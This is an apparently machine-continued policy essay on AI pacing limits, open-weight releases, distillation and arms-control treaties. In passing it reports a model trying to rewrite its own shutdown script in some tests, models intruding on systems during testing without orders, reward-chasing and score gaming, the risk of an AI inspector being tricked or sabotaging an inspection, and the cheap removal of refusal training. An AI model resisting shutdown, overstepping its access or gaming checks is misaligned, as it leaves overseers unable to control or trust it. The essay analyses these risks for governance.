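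Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published Anthropic's own scores and called perplexity an excellent research tool with three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it covers only pretraining. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and can add a great deal of ability without changing the score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison, which used Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests.

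| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Across three versions, Claude Sonnet also rose from 130 to 140 on the index with almost no change in perplexity.

Kaplan also expects companies to game any score that decides whether they may continue, and to rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase points or pursue the wrong goals. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes another problem from Kaplan's post, that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

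Other critics doubt that companies can compare their perplexity scores at all, because developers use different test texts and divide text into tokens differently. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief questioned in general terms whether scores are comparable, and Google DeepMind researchers said that a low score does not prove a model accurate. Pachocki had conceded much of this, including the omission of reinforcement learning. Kaplan's figures therefore make a strong case against perplexity as the only trigger, but OpenAI proposed it alongside other evaluations.

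A treaty based on perplexity would also lose the main advantage of a compute cap, which is that chips and buildings are visible from outside. An inspector would have to run the developer's unfinished model on a secret test text and confirm that it was the real model. Buying access to the finished product would not be enough, because the score describes the model before reinforcement learning. Software approved by all parties could run the test in a sealed part of a chip without exposing the model, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that current chips may not be secure enough against a determined state.

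A cap on total training compute covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so companies couldn't avoid it by shifting compute from one to the other. But it doesn't cover the compute a finished model uses to answer. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, found that AI laws in several jurisdictions rest on the assumption that larger pretraining runs are how models become more capable, at a time when companies were turning to models that reason at length before they answer.

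Kaplan prefers to combine tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how far AI speeds up AI research, outside auditors based inside the company, and a delay before companies use a new model to build its successor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed that outsiders check how a company divides its compute. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit the share of compute used to make AI more capable. They want a definition of capability research that still works when companies relabel their projects, and they would rather it include some harmless work than miss work that counts. To apply that definition, inspectors would need access inside the company that no government has yet granted a foreign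 inspector.

### Releases that help inspectors

When outsiders can test public models, other governments can check what developers say about them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests, run at METR, and finds that public models' ability to do AI research was rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. But Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, and the last scored far above the best public one. A treaty partner who could test only public models would have underestimated how capable Anthropic's models were.

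Public models could also expose cheating. One of Scher's 28 methods is to test models for unexplained gains in ability. If a company sells a model much better than the permitted compute should allow, other signatories have grounds to ask how. To use this method, they need to know what a good developer can achieve with 10²⁴ FLOP, and the most useful evidence would be released models whose developers disclose the compute they used. The company can always answer that it found a better algorithm, which would be a complete defence under a treaty that doesn't limit research.

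Capable AI may also make inspection easier. Scher suggests that an AI reviewer could read all the code at a high-risk company and report only whether it contains forbidden research, so no foreign inspector would see the rest. This would ease the conflict between transparency and security more than any other check on software, because it limits what the inspecting side learns. It works only if both sides can trust that the company cannot trick the reviewer, that the reviewer will not sabotage the inspection, and that it reads all the code. A model that outsiders have been able to attack and test for months is a better candidate than one that only its developer has seen.

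The same skill at reading code could help someone cheat on a treaty. A model as good at finding software flaws as Mythos might find them in the tamper-resistant chips and sensors that the treaty depends on. Inspectors could use the model to find and fix those flaws before installing the devices, if its developer gave them access as early as it gave it to banks and software companies.

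## What changes when model weights are published?

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched its Kimi K3 model on its own servers on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the weights for anyone to download on 27 July. Before the upload, an order from Beijing to withdraw K3 would have covered every copy in use. Afterwards, it would have covered only the copies Moonshot runs itself.

Monitoring, filtering and banning customers all require control over access to the model, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Developers who publish their weights must rely mainly on refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can often reverse this training easily. In their 20 November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China put the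 cost of removing one leading model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing.

The developer also can't see how people use copies of the model that they run themselves. The US Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced AI (CAISI, now CAISSI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, by downloading the weights and running them on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai received none of the requests. Criminals can do the same. The two House committees cite public reports that whoever broke into several South Korean banks in September and October used a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. When an attacker uses a hosted model, investigators can ask the company for its records, but the developer of a downloaded model has no such records.

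### What an agreement can still limit

After an open release, governments can still agree to cap the training of later models. They can also promise not to use the published model for certain purposes, but nobody could check through the developer whether they kept that promise. A training cap can also miss models adapted from published ones, because adapting a model takes far less compute than the original training. Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen family in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission.

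Inspectors might instead watch the computers that run the model. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists K3 among four Chinese models with at least two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At one byte per parameter, a two-trillion-parameter model fills the memory of 25 Nvidia H100 chips. The MIRI draft treaty would require anyone with more than 16 H100s to keep them in a monitored facility, so it would cover a K3 user with that setup. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces the number to 13, which is under the limit. Several other Chinese models have about one trillion parameters and need only 13 chips without that compression.

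In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), an engineer at Z.ai says that publishing weights changes little, because most people lack the compute to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China, and the United States, which has the compute, already has better models. That may be right about large campaigns, but a single attack is cheap. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at breaking into its simulated company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. *Open-weight models* reports that in October, Epoch AI researchers used the newer GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each.

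### How far open models trail the frontier

To measure the lag, testers give an open model and several older closed models the same tasks, find the closed model with the most similar results, and count the months between the two release dates. UK AISI used 70 short hacking tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. It also used simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the networks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combined benchmarks in several fields using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates both how hard the questions are and how able the test-takers are.

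| Published | Tester | Models compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open and closed, general ability | About 3 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, general ability | About 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed, general ability | 4 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models, general ability | About 6 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models, hacking | About 4 |
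| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 |

UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap shrank on its tests. The gap in general ability, as measured by Epoch AI, did not shrink over a similar period. The two organisations measure different things, and neither has enough data over time to show a trend.

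The measured gap between open and closed models depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* analyzes 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and by 4 to 6 months on public ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit that pattern. The model scored 91 on a public set of graduate-level science questions, against 96 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 42 against 78 on a private test of rewriting programs in another language. The public set may also be too easy to separate good models. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for coding, while CAISI found it clearly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its own coding test.

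Early impressions of Kimi K3 went further than later tests supported. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported on 17 July that K3 had beaten the best American models in a ranking of front-end coding, the work of building what users see on a website. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put K3 well behind them at hacking. On a simulated network attack of 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. When given 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, K3 never took full control, while the best models did so about 20 times. However, K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts.

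A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that K3 was about six months behind, and added that fewer months separate the models than before but "the months are denser now". If progress at the frontier has sped up, a steady six-month lag means a growing gap in what the models can do.

### What the lag leaves negotiators

UK AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare before anyone can download a model that hacks as well as today's best. Governments have roughly the same time to agree on who should have that ability. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks at a comparable level. By then the United States and China had only just begun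 their AI dialogue.

The comparison with Mythos covers one skill, and it comes from a competitor of Z.ai. Epoch AI's broader index gives GLM-5.3 a lag of 6 to 7 months, which is still a short time for negotiating a binding agreement. The 1963 test ban took years of talks after support for it began to grow. Governments that start negotiating only after an ability has been demonstrated will probably finish after somebody has published the weights of an equivalent model. To control an ability before it spreads, they would have to agree on a rule covering it before any model has it, when the danger is easiest to dismiss.

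### Distillation

Selling access to a model can also spread its abilities, though less completely, because rivals can distil it, training their own models on its answers without seeing its weights. Those answers serve as worked examples that would otherwise take a great deal of human effort or compute to produce. If a rival then publishes its own weights, some of the closed model's ability ends up in a model that nobody can recall.

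American officials and companies make most of the accusations. The chairmen wrote in the House report that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. The report attributes much of China's apparent progress to abilities extracted this way. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Its editors thought the weak hacking results were consistent with the charge.

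They are consistent with copying, because American companies block many hacking requests, which leaves a copier less to learn from. But a company that had fewer chips or focused on coding could produce the same pattern. Luong offers another explanation for China's progress, arguing that openness itself lets its developers innovate close to the frontier despite their lack of chips. Both explanations could be true. The Institute for Progress's estimate of about 6.5 months is still the only figure for distillation's overall effect.

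Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is some evidence that withholding a model does not prevent others from catching up. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, so Z.ai is very unlikely to have copied it on a large scale. However, Anthropic began selling a related model, with safeguards, in June.

### Why the number of holders matters

If each holder of a capability independently keeps a rule with probability 0.95, the chance that all *n* holders keep it is 0.95ⁿ.

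| Holders | Chance that all keep the rule |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 0.21 |

The 0.95 is invented for illustration. For ten holders to be as reliable together as three, each would need a probability of about 0.985 of keeping the rule.

In practice, holders do not decide independently whether to comply. *Red Lines* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers with powerful models that anyone can download. Adding three American companies makes ten developers, but they are subject to only two governments. If each government could make its companies obey, the relevant number would be closer to two, and the chance that everyone complies would be 0.90. Dependence can also lower the chance of compliance, since a company that sees a rival break the rule has a reason to break it too. The probability of compliance also varies between holders,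 because people who download a model to attack something are the least likely to keep a rule against attacks.

Once a model's weights are published, the ten developers no longer decide whether a rule on its use is kept. If 100,000 people held the model and each independently had a 99.99 per cent chance of keeping the rule, the chance that none of them broke it would be about 1 in 22,000. A rule that can tolerate some breaches, as laws against fraud do, may still be worth having. But for the most dangerous abilities, governments would want a rule that is never broken, which is not feasible with so many holders.

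### The case for openness

Counting holders only as risks leaves out the benefits of publishing weights. Most holders are companies, researchers and public bodies that would otherwise depend on a few foreign suppliers. UK AISI notes that they can run an open model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research, including part of UK AISI's own, is impossible without the weights.

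Open weights also make it easier for one government to check another country's models. CAISI could test GLM-5.2's abilities in software, science, mathematics, and hacking, and its resistance to misuse, without asking Z.ai for anything. When UK AISI and CAISI tested K3, it was still available only through hosting, and the hosting arrangements limited them to a few hacking tests, so their estimate of its ability was less certain. A treaty partner that distrusts the developer gets better evidence from a downloaded model than from a demonstration on the developer's servers.

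Open models may be the only ones that most countries can use for defence. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* notes that only a few hundred approved organisations have access to the American models that are best at hacking, and that whoever draws up such a list cannot know who will be attacked next. Hugging Face, for example, used a Chinese open model to fight off a break-in. Critics answer that attackers adapt faster than defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability* quotes Papadatos, who says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. Barnett and Scher think defence is a poor answer for some technologies, especially biological weapons, because they seem much easier to use than to defend against.

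The most important argument about published weights, for international agreements, is that they weaken monopolies. A government that can use strong AI only through a foreign company has good reason to suspect that limits on AI are meant to keep it dependent. Gu Lingyun, a Chinese scholar, told a meeting at China's Supreme People's Court in May that open weights were digital infrastructure with "implications for sovereignty". A ministry that has the weights can run a model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut it off. A government with the weights might accept a cap on frontier AI more readily, since it would keep the models it already uses. But it would also have less to gain from joining an agreement. Belfield's plan for an international AI agency offers chips to countries that sign, which is worth less to a country that already has a free model good enough for its needs.

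China has made openness central to its appeal abroad. Cheung and Wang report that downloads of Chinese open models passed those of American ones in 2025, and that Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Qwen. Access to models is also the main thing the World AI Cooperation Organization offers its members. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, expects countries that adopt the models to also accept Chinese technical standards and governance norms.

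Publishing weights also helps China make up for its shortage of chips, because outsiders can improve the models and Chinese chipmakers can tune their products to them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May that China had 5 per cent as much compute as the United States. A treaty that banned open weights altogether would therefore hurt China far more than the United States. A ban on publishing only the few most dangerous models would hurt China much less, and Chinese officials and companies have begun to move in that direction.

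### Restrictions in Washington and Beijing

The House report followed a seven-month inquiry into why American companies use Chinese models. Airbnb used one for customer support, and the coding company Cursor built its main model on one from Moonshot. The chairmen compared the models to Huawei's network equipment, which cost American taxpayers billions to replace, and argued that a downloaded model is harder to trace because people can rename it and build it into other products. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

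They do not want fewer open models in general. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that they proposed a "national American open-weight initiative", whose developers would get public computing power and lawful access to American frontier models for training, the method they accuse Chinese companies of abusing. If Congress funded it, the United States would have its own reason to resist limits on publishing weights. Cheung and Wang note that Washington also has no legal tool for controlling weights at present, and that a 2025 export rule, withdrawn before it took effect, exempted published weights.

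China may go further. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries proposed requiring export licences for the weights and private source code of any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on any of several measures. ChinaTalk points out that no released Chinese model has reached the compute threshold, so for now most cases would depend on the other two criteria. Companies must already register such exports while the draft is pending. Models that are already public are exempt, which gives developers a reason to publish quickly.

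It is uncertain how strictly Beijing would apply the licences. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* quotes the commerce ministry on preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control, but also reports that the ministry promised streamlined procedures for open-source exports, such as automatic licensing. If officials always granted the licences, the system would record exports without restricting them. ChinaTalk adds that the controls also protect intellectual property, and that China has used the same catalogue to gain leverage through rare earths and battery materials. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that in July Xi called for both encouraging open source and keeping AI secure and controllable, and concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

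Several companies have acted before the rules are final. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of their newest models. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approval to publish the weights of a model already cleared for its website. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the policy has three levels. DeepSeek may publish a model that is weaker than the strongest open model in each area of risk. A model that equals or beats the strongest open model needs further analysis, safeguards and approval. DeepSeek will not publish a model at the global frontier without documented evidence of a safety margin below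 its red lines.

DeepSeek will also test these models without the protections that run on its own servers, as a downloader would run them. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the safety organisation Concordia AI had recently found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the provider's filters and in 12 per cent with them.

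The policy makes sense for one company, since publishing a model weaker than one already available adds little danger. It would be flawed as an international rule because the first level depends on what is already public. One reckless release anywhere would therefore raise the level at which everyone else could publish without review.

### One model under three kinds of release

Suppose Moonshot had been choosing whether to give K3 to a dozen selected organisations, sell access to it, or publish its weights. Each choice would leave governments with different options.

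| Possible agreement | Restricted release | Paid access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline for incidents | Developer can identify every user | Developer has records to share | Works, but without the developer's records |
| Ban on certain uses | Developer can enforce it closely | Developer can enforce it imperfectly | Only police and courts can enforce it |
| Withdrawal of the model | Possible | Possible, though distilled copies remain | Impossible |
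| Ban on publishing its weights | Possible | Possible | Too late |
| Cap on training later models | Possible | Possible, but rivals have learned something | Possible, but everyone starts with this model |

A ban on publishing weights deserves more attention than it gets. Inspecting data centres for secret training is hard, but any government can see when weights are published. The ban would mainly have to bind the developers near the frontier, of whom there are still perhaps a dozen. It could not stop theft or an anonymous leak, and it would lose its purpose as soon as a company outside the agreement published the weights of an equally capable model.

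Governments could also agree on a minimum wait between launching a model and publishing its weights. Moonshot published K3's weights eleven days after launch, which gave UK AISI and CAISI time to publish only a preliminary assessment, four days before the weights came out. A wait of several months would let testers finish and defenders repair the flaws they found. Moonshot would lose little revenue, since it could sell access during the wait, and it could still publish the weights afterward.

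## How do releases affect agreements on cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, nuclear arms and biology?

An agreement could regulate AI itself, for example by capping training compute or requiring a minimum wait before developers publish weights. States have also agreed on, or are negotiating, rules for cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, nuclear arms and biological weapons, all of which AI can make more dangerous. Releases affect the rules for cyberattacks most directly, because a general-purpose model that can break into networks can be used as a weapon with little else. In the other fields, a released model is at most one of the things needed to make a weapon, and armed forces often build the most important AI themselves and never release it.

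### Cyberattacks

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace, and the General Assembly endorsed them. Among other things, states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure or knowingly let attackers operate from their territory, and they should encourage people to report software flaws responsibly. In July 2025 the UN's members agreed to set up a permanent forum for these discussions. The norms have no inspectors and depend on governments naming whoever breaks them, which requires knowing who did it.

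The relevant AI ability is finding and exploiting software flaws without human help, and it improved very quickly in 2026. In April, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, which it expected no model released in 2026 to solve. Unlike the earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of the target systems in all 12 runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the older GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that it finished, and that GPT-5.6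 Sol never did. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

The test was easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, one of the usual Windows protections was off, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Most real companies also use cloud services, which Zero Energy lacked. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks by themselves. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that in a separate test on real software and hardware the model solved 39 per cent of hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none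 in the most difficult category.

Real attacks have changed less than the test scores. The NCSC reviewed 337 incidents for its 2026 annual report and found that most successful attacks still exploited familiar weaknesses. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026) reports that none of the AI use the NCSC observed had made a new class of attack possible. The review came out a month before the Zero Energy results. The NCSC now expects downloadable models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027.

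If hacking ability becomes cheap and widely available, attacks could be harder to attribute to a state. Investigators compare an attacker's tools, servers, habits and choice of target with what they know about particular groups. The skill an attack required is also evidence, because for years only a few governments could break into well-defended networks. Suppose that four governments have the necessary skill and are equally likely suspects, and that the other evidence is five times as likely if government A did it as if any one of the others did. The probability that A did it is then 5/(5 + 3), or 63 per cent. If a release gives 36 more groups the same skill, and they are equally likely suspects, the probability falls to 5/(5 + 39), or 11 per cent. To be as confident as before, investigators would need evidence that is 65 times as likely if A did it as if any one of the others did.

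These numbers are invented, and the drop would usually be smaller because most of the new groups would have no reason to attack that target. But a government could still deny an attack more easily, and others would find it harder to justify retaliation. This lowers the probability of detection in the compliance calculation from the first section.

Developers of hosted models keep records that may identify an attacker better than the traces a human hacker leaves, an advantage over downloaded models. But these records help enforce the UN norms only if other governments believe what an American company tells them about its customers, and Chinese officials might well not.

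In the summer of 2026, models broke into systems during developers' tests, though nobody had ordered them to. A government that traces an intrusion to a company abroad must now consider that it may have been an accident. The norm on territory applies to states that *knowingly* allow attacks, so an accident would probably not breach it, but the victim may not believe the intrusion was accidental. The US–China incident channel would be most useful in such a case.

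A release can also support the norms, because the same models help defenders find flaws, and wide access would let every country repair its own software. Selective access can work against the norm on reporting flaws if one country's companies learn about weaknesses in shared software before others do. Chinese analysts feared this when Anthropic chose its partners for Mythos Preview.

### Signatures that inspectors would rely on

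Verification also depends on cryptography. If an inspector leaves a sensor in a foreign data centre, its readings need a digital signature, a code that only the sensor's secret key can produce and that anyone can check. Otherwise the host could replace the readings with fake ones. The monitoring stations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty sign their data for the same reason.

In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack by Mythos Preview on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) notes that the designers included researchers at Leiden and at the Dutch research centre CWI. HAWK had reached the third round of an American competition for new standards after two years of expert review.

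HAWK's security depends on how hard it is to recognise that two lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are the same grid in different positions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would allow an attack if someone could find it efficiently. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how two copies of the model considered this idea. One rejected it too early, the other found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed. The search took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The supervising researcher was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly advised on how to organise the work.

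The attack roughly halves the effective length of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to break, and no deployed system uses HAWK. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) adds that the attack does not work on Falcon, a related scheme that is becoming a standard, because Falcon relies on a different mathematical problem.

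Anthropic's post doesn't discuss treaties, so the points here about inspections are inferences. A treaty's sensors and chips might stay in place for decades, while the HAWK signature scheme lost much of its strength in less than three days of work. A party that found such a weakness in the treaty's signatures could keep it secret and forge its own readings. Early access to the best models would reduce this risk if all parties or a neutral body had it. Negotiators could also require devices whose signature scheme inspectors can replace. Checking reported weaknesses would take skilled people. Anthropic needed two researchers for nearly a month to gain confidence in another of Mythos Preview's attacks, on a deliberately weakened version of the AES cipher.

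### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. States have discussed limits on them for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has 128 parties, and its protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's seventh review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Member states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

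The result was weaker than most members wanted. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a short time, and seven of them, led by no major military power, had formally proposed negotiations (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). The United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, and any one of them could block a decision because the convention works by consensus. Russian objections over procedure forced the conference to cancel several meetings (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). The experts can still start from the elements of a possible instrument that they agreed on before the conference, though they had not agreed on its legal status (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

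There is little sign that general-purpose models have changed any state's position on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel were already resisting a treaty in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Support elsewhere also looks steady. In the General Assembly's disarmament committee, 164 states voted in 2023 for a resolution that mainly expressed concern and asked for a report. In October 2026, 163 voted for one that called for negotiating an instrument. The wars in Ukraine and Sudan could by themselves explain the firmer demand. Ukraine, which uses drones with autonomous functions, was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї* (2026).

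The AI in autonomous weapons is usually not a frontier model. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that many drones in Ukraine have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of an attack. That task needs a small image-recognition program that runs on the drone. Releasing a better chatbot would not change such programs much, although a better coding model could help more groups write them. Johnson's *From AI to 'killer robots'* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres was talking about AI chips when he spoke in July about civilian technology moving to the battlefield.

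General-purpose models matter more in planning. Mother Jones reports that the Pentagon has used tools including Anthropic's Claude in the war against Iran. A treaty on weapons that choose their own targets would probably not cover a model that recommends targets to an officer, even if the officer approved hundreds a day and spent only a few seconds on each. As more capable models are released, militaries could do more of their targeting this way, so a treaty might need to specify how much time and information the officer must have.

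The strongest argument that releases could help is that they may spread the technology beyond governments. The UN human rights office has warned that weapons targeting people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals. The United States and Russia both have reason to prevent that, even if they want such weapons for themselves. But under the consensus rule, a release would have to change both governments' minds, however many other countries it persuaded. Supporters could instead negotiate elsewhere, as other states did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined.

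### Nuclear arms

The United States and China have made two joint statements about human control of weapons. In Lima in November 2024, 17 months before Mythos Preview, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that China had until then resisted a public declaration and, reportedly, nuclear arms talks of any kind for months.

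The understanding from Shenzhen in November 2026 is broader and less clear. Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He did not define a major action, and "involved" is weaker than "control", since a person who presses a button on a computer's advice is involved. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carries remarks from the state news agency Xinhua in which Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but did not mention weapons. The two governments may have agreed to everything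 Bessent described, but only the American side has said so.

Neither understanding limits weapons, and outsiders would find it difficult to check whether a person made a decision. The understandings are mainly useful as a shared promise that each side finds easy to keep. No government wants to give a computer the power to start a nuclear war, and a release seems unlikely to change that.

In July 2026 more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, met near Rome and called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. Their declaration, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), also calls on nuclear states to review how vulnerable their forces are to manipulation by AI and to prevent cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. Such attacks are where AI models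 that can hack bear most directly on nuclear arms, because a state that fears an intruder could disable its command system may want to launch sooner in a crisis. The Zero Energy results do not show that such an intrusion is possible, because command systems are not ordinary office networks. Clarke (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network called the declaration a useful starting point whose practical value depends on governments turning it into rules.

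AI could also affect the size of nuclear arsenals. Nuclear states hide submarines at sea and move missiles around on trucks so that some would survive a surprise attack. If AI could find them by combining satellite images, sonar and other data, governments might refuse to reduce their arsenals. If a state wants 20 launchers to survive, and an attacker could find and destroy a share *q* of its force, the state needs 20/(1 − *q*) launchers. When *q* is 0.5, it needs 40, so a state with 100 could agree to give up 60. If better tracking raises *q* to 0.8, it needs all 100, and at 0.9 it would need 200.

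This calculation leaves out decoys, missile defences and the difficulty of striking every launcher at once. It also concerns a technology that armed forces would build with secret data and never sell. A commercial release might contribute indirectly, by showing what is possible or by giving a weaker military an open model to adapt. Nobody has shown that this has happened, and nuclear reductions faced many other obstacles before 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026.

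The same tracking would help to verify a treaty, because other states could count mobile missiles without sending inspectors. The silos that satellites counted in the 1970s were hard to destroy even when everyone knew where they were. But a missile on a truck is protected mainly by being hard to find, so whatever lets other states count it also lets them attack it. Coe and Vaynman described this conflict between transparency and security.

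### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no system for checking compliance. Negotiators tried to add one until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. In December 2022 the members set up a working group on compliance, verification and other subjects, according to a US government statement, *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*, published by EIN Presswire.

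Evidence is mixed on how much current models help attackers. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that models outperformed researchers with PhDs on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not otherwise have done. But in a 2025 laboratory study by Active Site, language models did not make novices more successful. The research organisations SecureBio and RAND reviewed transcripts of the novices' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier.

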